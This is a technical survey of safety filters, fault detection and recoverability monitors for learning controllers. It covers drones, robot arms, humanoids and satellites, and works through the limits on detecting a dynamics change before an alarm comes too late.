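The filters and planners above work with any controller, including one that is still learning. But a theorem about learning behind a safety filter may leave out the time between a change and the alarm. Engineers who rely on such a theorem need to know which steps of its proof fail during that time.

### A theorem that needs a perfect filter

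Engineers often assume that a safety filter limits how well a controller can learn its task. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. In their setting, the learning controller proposes an action a in state s, and the filter replaces it with φ(s, a). Let Ω be the largest set of states in which some controller can keep the system away from failure forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in Ω. The filter is perfect if

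- φ(s, a) is safe for every proposed action a
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that neither the filter nor the dynamics ever change. The proofs of its three claims each use these assumptions differently.

The first claim is that the system stays safe throughout training, because it starts in Ω and every filtered action keeps it there. But whether an action is safe depends on the dynamics. After a motor fails, the filter may still pass an action that takes the system out of Ω. The failure may also shrink the set of states from which the system can stay safe, so that staying in the old Ω is no longer enough.

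The second claim is that any learning algorithm proven to converge for a fixed decision problem also converges with the filter in place. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment and assumes that neither the filter nor the dynamics change. A fault during training breaks that assumption, and so does installing a new filter after the alarm.

The third claim is that the controller loses no performance in the long run. The best long-run reward obtainable from a state satisfies

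value(s) = max over a of [reward(s, a) + γ · expected value of the next state]

where γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Behind the filter, the maximum runs over everything the filter can output. For the best safe controller, it runs over all safe actions. The two conditions on a perfect filter make these the same set, so the best achievable values are equal.

A filter that keeps a reserved margin violates the second condition, because it alters some actions that are safe under the present dynamics. The argument still works for a smaller set than Ω, as long as the filter always has an action that keeps the system inside that set. Learning then converges to the best controller among those that keep the margin. A drone that must hover 0.5 m from the wall may inspect it less well than one that can go closer, but it can still learn to inspect the wall as well as possible from that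 distance.

The theorem can even cover faults if the state includes whether the motor works. The chance of a failure is then part of the fixed dynamics, and Ω contains only states from which the system would survive one. However, the filter receives the whole state as input, so it detects the failure at the next step. In Yang and Ozay's five-state example, q2 is still usable when detection is this fast, but not when it is delayed.

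The training method also makes the controller depend on the filter. When the controller proposes an unsafe action, the filter replaces it, and the controller receives the reward for the replacement. Training therefore doesn't discourage unsafe proposals, and even a fully trained drone may keep accelerating toward the wall, so that the filter has to stop it. This is harmless while the filter's model is right. After the wind changes, the controller's acceleration may add to the drift, so the margin has to allow for it even after training.

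Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback, and allowed the action only if the robot could come almost to a stop without a collision. In five training runs per task, the robot never broke a safety limit, and it performed at least as well as robots trained without a filter. A second filter, using a neural network's estimate of safety, reduced violations but did not prevent them all. The dynamics stayed the same throughout, so the tests cover only the case where the theorem's main assumption holds.

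### Acting when confidence in the model falls

Fisac and colleagues allow for a partly wrong model by treating everything it leaves out as an unknown disturbance d(x) that depends on the state x. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements, to turn the residuals into an interval for the disturbance at each state. In their experiments, each interval should contain the true disturbance with 95% probability.

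The software then calculates a safety function V(x), which is the closest the system would ever come to failure from state x if a safe policy acted optimally against the worst disturbances within the intervals. The learned controller can take any action while V is positive, and the safe policy takes over when V reaches zero.

This rule alone would depend on the model being right at V = 0. But the main theorem requires the model to be right only on one level set, the set of all states with the same value of V. Suppose V is now 1.5 m, and the true disturbance lies within its interval at every state where V is 1 m. The safe policy can then keep the system at least 1 m from failure forever, even if the model is wrong everywhere else. The state cannot jump, so it would have to pass through V = 1 m to get closer to failure, and there the safe policy works as calculated.

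If the model is already wrong, the guarantee therefore depends on where it is wrong. A fan that disturbs only the air near the wall may leave a level set farther out where the intervals still hold, and the drone is safe if the safe policy takes over before the drone crosses it. A wind that fills the room may exceed the intervals on every level set. The theorem then no longer applies, though the safe policy may still save the drone because the wind may not always push in the worst direction.

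Which level sets are intact is uncertain, so Fisac and colleagues define global confidence as the probability, given all the data so far, that at least one level set between the current value of V and zero is intact. If the safe policy takes over when this confidence falls to 95%, the system stays safe from then on with a probability of at least 95%, as long as the statistical model of the disturbance is sound.

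However, a level set contains infinitely many states, and the cited numerical methods can handle only about 25 points at a time. The flights therefore used a local confidence, the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within its interval. This is a lower bound on the probability that the safe policy will maintain or increase V at that moment. It doesn't give a probability of staying safe for the rest of the flight.

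The framework also gives a time for which the model stays reliable. Let m be how far the current disturbance is inside its interval. If the disturbance and the interval vary from state to state at rates of at most L₁ and L₂, and the state changes at a speed of at most C, the disturbance stays within its interval for at least

m / ((L₁ + L₂) C)

The formula gives 0.1 s if m is 0.5, the two rates add up to 1 and C is 5. It covers only changes that the drone meets by moving, such as flying into a draught. If someone switches on a fan, the disturbance changes even while the drone stands still, and it may leave its interval at once.

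Sudden changes cause a second problem, because the Gaussian process treats old and new readings at the same state as measurements of the same quantity. Suppose the drone's interval is ±2 m/s², its accelerometer has the same noise as before (4 m/s², 200 readings per second), and a wind of 3 m/s² begins while feedback holds the drone in place. The safe policy takes over when the local confidence falls to 50%, which happens when the estimated wind reaches 2 m/s². If the software calculated the interval just before the wind began, this takes about 31 readings, or 0.15 s. If the drone hovered there for 5 s in calm air after the calculation, the 1,000 calm readings lower the estimate, and the safe policy takes over only after about 10 s of wind.

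Old data delayed the model-bank filter in the same way, but its window discarded them after a few steps. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that older readings count for less. For a sudden change, an engineer would have to choose how fast readings lose weight, with the usual trade-off between delay and false alarms.

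In one of their flights, the monitor corrected a model that was wrong from the start. A quadrotor began with a cautious bound of ±1.5 m/s² on the disturbance. After 10 s of flight, the software replaced this bound with intervals learned from the little data it had, a calculation that took about 2 s. The new safe set was too large. As the drone descended, it measured disturbances close to the edge of the intervals, and the safe policy repeatedly stopped it from approaching the floor. Once the software had recalculated the intervals from 20 s of data, the drone resumed its path without further interventions of this kind. The early response worked because the disturbances approached the edge of the intervals while the drone still had room above the floor.

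### Recalculating the safe set during operation

After an alarm, a controller could calculate a new safe set instead of relying on a fallback that engineers prepared in advance. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, do this by correcting the old barrier function h step by step. Their basic algorithm, RefineCBF, stores h on a grid of states and repeats the update

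new h(x) = min{ℓ(x), h(x) + Δ · H(x)}

Here ℓ(x) measures how far x is from the nearest failure state. H(x) is the highest rate of change of h that the controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance, and it is negative where h must fall. If the updates converge, the states with h ≥ 0 form a safe set for the new conditions.

Starting from the old function saves time, but the correction is still slow compared with the robot. In the tests, Δ was 0.1 s, so after k updates the robot can avoid failure for at least k × 0.1 s from any state with h ≥ 0. The hardware ran 2 to 5 updates per second, so each second of computing extended this assurance by only 0.2 to 0.5 s. The filter issued 50 commands per second and therefore used each unfinished version of h for 10 to 25 commands.

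The old function is too cautious if the change enlarges the safe region, for example because the wind drops, but it marks some unsafe states as safe if the change shrinks the region. RefineCBF gives no guarantee until it has converged again, and an intermediate update may even add unsafe states to the set. A second version, SafeAdapt-RefineCBF, prevents this by only lowering h until the set has shrunk to one in which the robot can remain, and then letting the set grow again. Tonkens and colleagues prove that the number of states wrongly marked as safe never rises from one update to the next, as long as conditions don't change again.

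But the robot may already be in one of those states. For example, the drone approaching the wall at 1 m/s can stop within 0.125 m in still air but needs 0.25 m in the 2 m/s² wind. If the wind begins when the drone is 0.2 m away and the software corrects h instantly, the correction removes the drone's state from the safe set, but the drone still hits the wall at 0.45 m/s even if it brakes at once.

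Tonkens and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest two ways to encourage a return to safety. The controller can steer toward the nearest state that is still in the safe set, or the filter can tighten its condition to allow for how fast the updates are lowering h. The second method may require more than the motors can deliver, and neither method helps if no command can save the robot.

If the robot has no fallback, recalculation time also counts as reaction time. In one hardware test, h converged in under 2 s after a drone found a hidden obstacle. The hovering drone needs 0.5 m of margin with a prepared fallback and a total delay of 0.5 s, but 12.5 m if it drifts for another 2 s while the software recalculates. An unfinished update may help the drone brake, but a guarantee can't be based on that. A prepared fallback could keep the drone safe during the calculation, and the refined h could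 then restore some of the drone's freedom.

In the wind test, a small drone had to fly through a narrow passage with a fan. It succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with updates and in none without them. However, the researchers simulated a sensor that measured the airflow directly, and they had already fitted the disturbance bounds for different fan speeds. The drone therefore didn't have to infer the wind from its own motion, which is the slow part of detection.

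A simulation with a wheeled robot shows the effect of computing time more clearly. The robot detected obstacles only when they came within range of its sensor. RefineCBF kept the robot safe when the algorithm ran on a graphics processor but not when it ran on an ordinary processor. HJ-Patch, a faster algorithm that updates only states near the edge of the safe set, succeeded in 9 of 10 runs on the ordinary processor. In the remaining run, the robot collided, possibly because two successive updates reached the filter late.

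### When alarms come too late for robot arms

Researchers can also measure how much time an alarm leaves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did so in *RESCUE* for simulated robot arms under two learned controllers, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Both are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers saved the complete state of the simulation every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted each failed run several times from each saved state, with small random changes to the arm's movements.

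Two responses were tested from each saved state. In one, the controller continued. In the other, a fixed script paused the arm, in some cases lowered it and opened the gripper, and then pulled it back before the controller resumed. A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. The results below cover the 66 failures of OpenVLA-OFT on a set of deliberately altered tasks, with each run limited to 220 steps.

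| Response | Failures with at least one recoverable state | Median last recoverable step |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 14 | 44 |
| Scripted recovery | 33 | 64 |
| Either of the two | 34 | 64 |

Whether a failure is recoverable thus depends on the response, just as membership in a recoverable set depends on the fallback. For the 13 failures that were recoverable with either response, the script moved the last recoverable step later by a median of 40 steps. But a fallback can also make recovery less likely. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its actions, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43 in one condition and from 51 of 87 to 41 in another.

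The study then compared these moments with the alarms of several monitors. One counted the steps since the arm had last moved noticeably, another measured how jerky the commands were, and others used the controller's internal signals or the disagreement between its sampled actions. If the controller simply continued, every monitor raised its alarm after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the runs where both times were defined. The step-counting monitor detected 88% of the 66 failures, but its average alarm came at step 133.

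With OpenVLA-OFT, alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, because the chance to recover often ended early in the run. The monitors' late alarms therefore do not show that the monitors were unusually slow. For this reason, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend comparing any monitor's timing with random alarms on the same runs.

Making the monitors more sensitive would not be enough either, because each false alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded. If the response to an alarm is to stop and start again, the researchers calculate that even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. For the step-counting monitor, which raises its alarms late, the limit was 1.0% on the altered tasks with OpenVLA-OFT, but its actual rate was 7.3%.

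All 262 failures in the study were timeouts rather than crashes. The robot had not finished its task by step 220, and the study did not test whether it had broken a safety limit. Some states count as unrecoverable only because too little time was left. The monitors predict whether the task will fail and don't compare the robot's motion with a dynamics model, so their delays don't show how long it takes to detect a mismatch. A 50% chance of success is far weaker than the certainty that a safety proof requires.

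Researchers could still answer the question for model mismatches by restarting from saved states. They would have to change the simulated dynamics partway through a run, restart it from each later state with the fallback in control, and compare the time of the last safe takeover with the time of the alarm.

### Half a second before a fall

For a walking robot, a late alarm can lead to physical damage. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, trained a monitor for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The monitor estimates whether a fixed balancing controller could still bring the robot to a stable stand within 3 s. That controller takes over when the estimated risk is too high or when the robot's state is too unlike those in the training data.

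The training data came from simulations with varying friction, body mass and motor strength. To find states near the limit of recovery, a second learned controller pushed the simulated robot into unfamiliar states the robot might still survive. On a test with strong pushes, about 94% of the states the monitor classed as recoverable were in fact recoverable.

Feng and colleagues then pushed the simulated robot while it walked, in 4,096 trials at each level of severity. At the highest level, pushes reached up to 250 N and lasted up to 0.3 s. The monitor warned before every fall, but the share of trials that ended in a fall dropped only from 12.2% to 8.9%. Even with a warning, the balancing controller may be unable to prevent the fall.

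Under these strongest pushes, an average of 0.58 s passed between a confident prediction of a fall and the torso touching the ground. The balancing controller takes over before this interval, at a much lower level of risk. The 0.58 s is the time left for a different fallback that would reduce the harm, for instance by bracing for the impact. Feng and colleagues think this may be enough time to activate such a fallback, but they neither test one nor state how long it would need.

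Even if that number were known, an average warning time would not be enough to show that a learned controller is protected before the alarm, just as the mean delay of a CUSUM test was not enough to set the drone's margin. The 3 s limit for regaining balance cannot replace the missing number, because it applies to the balancing controller and is well above the time that controller typically needs.

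In another test, the researchers degraded the walking controller with heavy sensor noise and blackouts. Even without pushes, the robot fell in 35% of trials. The monitor reduced this to 10.6%, but the balancing controller had to take over at least once in 93% of trials.

A change in the robot's surroundings could be harder to detect. The monitor's inputs describe the robot's posture and motion but not the floor's friction. A robot that steps onto ice more slippery than any floor in training may have the same posture and speed as on dry ground. The monitor would then give the same estimate as before, with no sign that the conditions were unfamiliar, until the foot began to slip.

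## What if danger arrives before any test can respond?

If the humanoid had to shorten its stride before its foot began to slip on the ice, a monitor that measures only posture and motion could not warn it in time, no matter how well it was trained.

### Two systems that look the same

Suppose a healthy system and a changed system produce the same measurements in response to the same commands, up to a critical moment. At that moment, the healthy system stays safe only if the command comes from a set U₀, and the changed system only if it comes from a set U₁. If the two sets have no command in common, no controller can keep both systems safe.

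This follows because a controller can choose commands only from what it has measured and done so far. The first measurement is the same in both systems, so the first command is the same, and so is the second measurement. This continues up to the critical moment, when the controller issues the same command to both systems. That command lies outside U₀ or outside U₁. Adding a detector doesn't help, because it works from the same measurements. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because a controller that picks from U₀ with probability q fails with probability at least 1 − q in the healthy system and at least q in the changed one, and one of these is at least 50%.

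The vessel whose backup unit heats when commanded to cool can be in danger before any test responds if it is already at the upper edge of its temperature range. If the fault occurs just before the controller acts at that point, no earlier measurement will show it.

The critical command may reveal the fault too late for the controller to respond safely. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, therefore counts only the evidence a controller can gather before "commitment", the first action that leaves no safe way to continue under one of the models still possible. In one example, each command u gives a reward of u but uses θu² of a device's limited thermal headroom. The wear θ is zero for a healthy device, and the sensor measures θu plus noise. Until the controller rules out wear, it can use only the headroom a worn device would have.

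That also limits the evidence. With the numbers from one of Saligrama's examples, the controller can collect an average of 1 unit of evidence (measured by the log-likelihood ratio, as in the CUSUM test), however long the device runs. Keeping the risk to a worn device below one in a million takes about 13.8 units. Saligrama's exact bound implies that a controller meeting this limit must keep treating a healthy device as worn in at least 90% of runs.

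*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) proves a similar limit for a controller that has only one measurement and no information about how the system drifts by itself. If the state is at the edge of the safe set, then for every command there is a drift that cancels its effect and pushes the state out. The paper also proves that even the shortest record of past motion removes this limit, because the controller can use the effect of its last command to correct the next one. However, this second result requires noise-free measurements and motors that can act directly on every state variable, as strongly as necessary. It doesn't apply to a drone, whose motors change its speed directly but its position only through its speed.

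### The limit on every test

With noisy sensors, the same data may come from either system, though with different probabilities. The total variation distance between two probability distributions P₀ and P₁ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

TV = max over events E of |P₀(E) − P₁(E)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Let P₀ and P₁ describe the data up to the deadline from the healthy and the changed system, both under the controller in use. One possible event is that the detector raises the alarm by the deadline, so

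P₁(alarm) ≤ P₀(alarm) + TV

for every detector. The probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed change therefore add up to at least 1 − TV. If acting on a false alarm is itself unsafe, as for the reversed vessel, the controller fails with probability at least (1 − TV)/2 in one of the two systems. With TV = 0, this is the 50% of the noise-free argument.

A false alarm is safe for the drone by the wall, because the drone can move away in calm air too. The inspection task limits how often false alarms are acceptable, and this limit restricts how well any detector can protect the drone in the wind.

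### Five centimetres from the wall

The drone hovers at rest 5 cm from the wall when the 2 m/s² wind begins, and its fallback controller can brake at 4 m/s². The margin formula requires 2T² metres for a delay of T seconds, so the fallback must start within 0.158 s. That leaves time for 31 readings at 200 readings per second.

With accelerometer noise of 4 m/s², the total variation distance between 31 calm and 31 windy readings is 0.84, so the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed detection add up to at least 16%. A detector could bring each down to about 8%, but an 8% chance of a false alarm every sixth of a second would make the drone useless.

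When false alarms must be rare, the limit is much stricter than the total variation distance suggests. The best possible test is still the sum of the residuals, and its chance of detecting the wind in n readings is

Φ((d/σ)√n − z)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and z is the threshold in standard deviations. For one false alarm in a million, z is again 4.75. The first term is 2.78, so the test detects the wind only 2.4% of the time. The table shows how this changes with less noise or a looser limit on false alarms in a 31-reading window.

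| Noise per reading | One false alarm in 1,000,000 | One in 1,000 | One in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 2.4% | 38% | 68% |
| 3 m/s² | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 2 m/s² | 79% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 1.4 m/s² | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Allowing more false alarms doesn't make the drone safe with the original sensor. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100, it would break off the inspection at least once every 16 seconds on average and still crash in a third of these winds.

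The calculation even favours the detector by giving it the exact strength of the wind and the time when it may begin. It also assumes that the fallback acts instantly. A reaction time of 0.1 s leaves only 11 readings and a 0.1% chance of detection. If detection had to come from the first windy reading, the best rule would be to test each reading separately. Tajer and Heydari obtain this rule, known as the Shewhart test, as a special case of their own rule.

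### Three reasons why an alarm cannot save the system

An engineer can find the cause of a crash by replacing parts of the system with ideal ones. If the drone still crashes when the alarm and the reaction are both instant, the fallback is too weak for the state it starts from. This happens if the wind is as strong as the brakes, or if the drone is already approaching at more than 0.45 m/s when the wind begins.

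If the drone survives with ideal parts, the engineer restores the real reaction time. A reaction time of 0.2 s is longer than the 0.158 s available, so even an alarm at the start of the wind would come too late.

At 5 cm, when the fallback reacts instantly, the measurements provide too little information to detect the mismatch reliably. Even with infinitely strong brakes, the drone would have only 0.22 s, or 44 readings, and the chance of detection would rise only to 7.5%.

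An empty p-fault-tolerant set means the dynamics are too fast everywhere, since a fault could drive the system into an unsafe state within p steps from any starting point. Even then, the design problem in *Fault detection via output-based barrier functions* has a formal solution, because an empty set satisfies all its conditions. Engineers therefore have to check that the set they get isn't empty. A non-empty set doesn't rule out the other two causes.

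If a fault has no finite detection bound, no number of measurements is enough to guarantee an alarm. Harirchi and Ozay suggest that a fault that never produces abnormal measurements may not matter much in operation. This holds only if the sensors measure everything that safety depends on. The barrier-function paper excludes systems in which a safety-critical variable has no effect on the measurements, because no function of the measurements can then certify safety. Even a finite bound may be too long, as when a test needs 40 readings to guarantee an alarm but a drone can take only 31 before it is in danger.

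### A thruster that no longer obeys

In 2021, thrusters on the newly docked Nauka module fired without a command, and the International Space Station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Bouvier, Panag and colleagues (2023) study this kind of fault in *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators*. The faulty actuator keeps its full strength but no longer responds to the controller. They assume that sensors measure what this actuator does and that the controller responds after a fixed delay.

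The delay weakens the fallback. Suppose that a vessel's temperature deviation x follows

rate of change of x = 0.2x + w + u

with time in minutes. A faulty unit adds w, anywhere between −1 and 1 degree a minute, and the controller can add u between −2 and 2. With no delay, the controller is twice as strong as the fault. But a deviation grows by itself, so after a delay of τ minutes the effect of w is e^(0.2τ) times as large. The controller can cancel it only if e^(0.2τ) ≤ 2, which means a delay of at most 3.5 minutes. With a delay of 4 minutes, no amount of room is enough.

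Bouvier and colleagues define the minimal correction time T_c as the shortest time, no less than the delay, after which the working actuators can cancel the effect of any unwanted input. If T_c is finite, the system can follow a planned path to within

ρ = (c/μ)(e^(μT_c) − 1)

provided that the working actuators also have enough strength left to steer. Here c is the strongest unwanted push, and μ limits how fast the dynamics can drive two states apart. The formula has the same form as the earlier bound for an error of known size. For the vessel, ρ is 2.5 degrees with a delay of 2 minutes and 4.1 degrees with 3 minutes.

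Bouvier and colleagues state that no target is certain to be reachable if T_c is infinite. This is true of the vessel but not of every system. A push changes both the drone's position and its speed, and no single command can cancel both, so its T_c is infinite. With enough room, the drone can still brake and fly back. The satellite in the paper's main example also has an infinite T_c, so the researchers give it a feedback controller that predicts the current state from delayed measurements. The proof for this controller assumes that the stray thrust changes only gradually.

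The simulated 600 kg satellite has five thrusters and circles another satellite at a distance of about 80 m to inspect it. Only thruster 4 can malfunction without making the planned path impossible to follow, because other thrusters can push in its direction and two more can together overpower it. If thruster 1 malfunctions and stays off, no other thruster can push in its direction, so the fallback is too weak even with an instant reaction.

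The researchers simulated a stray thruster 4 with several delays. Without a fault, the mission needs 0.16 kg of fuel.

| Stray thrust | Delay | Largest position error | Fuel used by working thrusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% of full power, gradual | 0.2 s | 1 mm | 1.3 kg |
| Up to 1%, gradual | 8 s | 4 mm | 1.4 kg |
| Up to 1%, gradual | 10 s | 3.1 m | 503 kg |
| Up to full power, gradual | 2 s | 29 cm | 360 kg |
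| Up to full power, switching on and off | 1 s | 51 cm | 345 kg |

The proven guarantee covered the 0.2 s delay but not the 8 s delay, though the satellite still stayed within 4 mm of its path at 8 s. At 10 s, the error was hundreds of times larger. A controller can therefore perform well far beyond its guarantee and then fail abruptly, so good performance at one delay is weak evidence about a slightly longer one. Even at 0.2 s, the combined error in position and speed peaked at seven times the guaranteed tolerance. The paper attributes this to sudden stops along the path that the simulation reproduced poorly.

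At full power, the satellite permanently left its path when the delay reached 3 s for the gradual thrust or 2 s for the switching thrust. The paper concludes that the controller completes the mission for any stray thrust if the delay is below 1 s, but acknowledges that at full power the satellite would run out of fuel first.

### What helps when detection cannot

The simplest remedy is to avoid states where danger can arrive before a test can respond. For a 99.9% chance of a timely alarm with its original sensor, the drone has to stay 3 m from the wall, as calculated earlier. It may not be able to inspect anything from that distance, so the operator may have to choose between flying close only on calm days and not flying close at all. If the p-fault-tolerant set is empty, no state is safe enough, and the engineers have to change the machine or the list of faults it must survive.

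Flying more slowly also leaves more time. A drone 5 cm from the wall and approaching at 0.1 m/s has 0.11 s left when the wind begins, compared with 0.16 s for one at rest, which can't slow down any further.

Better sensors are the direct solution when the measurements provide too little information. For a 99.9% chance of detection at 5 cm, the drone needs an accelerometer with noise of 1.4 m/s² or one that takes about 1,560 readings per second with independent noise. Alternatively, a fast position sensor that is never off by more than 1.5 mm would guarantee an alarm in time, according to the earlier bound of √(32ε/d).

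What a sensor measures can matter more than its precision. Saligrama compares two sensors on the device with limited headroom after the same short, safe trial. One responds only to the current command, so it provides no further evidence once the command returns to zero. The other measures the remaining headroom and keeps providing evidence, because the trial has left a worn device with less headroom than a healthy one.

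The controller has to leave room for the error that remains, however good its data. In another of Saligrama's examples, a vehicle estimates its braking strength from earlier stops and then approaches a wall at the highest speed its estimate allows. It hits the wall half the time, whether it has made ten earlier stops or ten thousand, because the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. More stops only reduce how far it overshoots. Suppose the true braking strength is 1 m/s² and each measurement has an error of 0.3 m/s². After 100 stops, the vehicle can reduce the chance of a collision to 0.1% by subtracting 0.09 m/s² from its estimate.

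Passive robustness avoids the need for an alarm. If the drone's well-damped position control accelerates it back at 50 m/s² for every metre of displacement, the wind can move the drone by only 4 cm. Countering the wind takes 2 m/s², half of the drone's available acceleration. But the drone must measure its position accurately and respond quickly.

A controller can also narrow down the possible faults and guard against those that remain. Saligrama simulated a system with eight possible fault locations and time for only 36 measurements, each at one location. On average, 3.6 locations were still possible at the deadline, and the controller protected all of them. Protecting all eight would have reduced performance compared with knowing the exact location, and narrowing the list recovered 28% of that loss.

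Hardware can limit the fault itself. With the stray thrust capped at 1% of full power, the satellite tolerated a delay of 8 s, but at full power it couldn't tolerate 3 s. A weaker disturbance is harder to detect, though. A windbreak that halves the acceleration from wind to 1 m/s² gives the drone 0.27 s instead of 0.16 s, but the chance of detecting the wind in that time falls from 2.4% to 0.2%. The windbreak makes the drone safe only if the remaining wind is weak enough for the safety proof to cover without an alarm.

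Hardware can also make the failure harmless. If the drone hovers 5 cm from the wall and nothing responds to the wind, it hits the wall at 0.45 m/s, an impact that a light cage around the propellers could absorb. From 3 m away, the same undetected wind would drive it into the wall at 3.5 m/s, so a caged drone may be safer close to the wall than at a moderate distance.

### Are such mismatches too rare to design for?

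An engineer may fairly accept some risk from a sudden strong wind, because almost no flight meets one at the worst possible moment and designing for it restricts every flight. A drone that must always stay 3 m from the wall to avoid an event its owner may never see can't do its task. But that doesn't justify leaving the strong wind out of the model and then calling the drone safe.

*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) considers a car that must stop before an obstacle. Its model assumes that obstacles never appear immediately in front of the moving car, because no controller could then stop in time. But the paper also shows that stricter assumptions can make a faulty controller provably safe by excluding the cases in which it fails. Someone who reads only the theorem cannot tell whether an assumption excludes situations that no controller could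 handle or failures that a better controller would avoid.

If the strong wind stays in the model, the calculation includes how often it occurs. Suppose such a wind begins once in 10,000 hours of hovering at 5 cm. The drone then crashes about once in 10,000 hours with or without the detector, which prevents only one crash in 40. If 1,000 drones each hover at that height for ten hours a day, about one will crash each day. The operator can see that safety depends on the weather, not the detector, and can decide whether the risk is acceptable.

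*Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) reports that performance standards for aircraft navigation already specify how soon an alert must come, and the worst-case probabilities of a missed detection and of a false alarm in a given period. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) proposes judging detectors in a similar way, by their worst-case probability of raising an alarm in time.

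Supporting a stated probability for a rare event takes a lot of data. To support a rate of one strong wind in 10,000 hours with 95% confidence, the operator needs about 30,000 hours of records with no strong wind. The records must also come from the conditions in which the drone will fly. A learned controller may start to fly more often in sheltered corners where gusts are stronger, and then the old rate no longer applies. No such rate exists for an attacker, who can wait until the drone is 5 cm from the wall.
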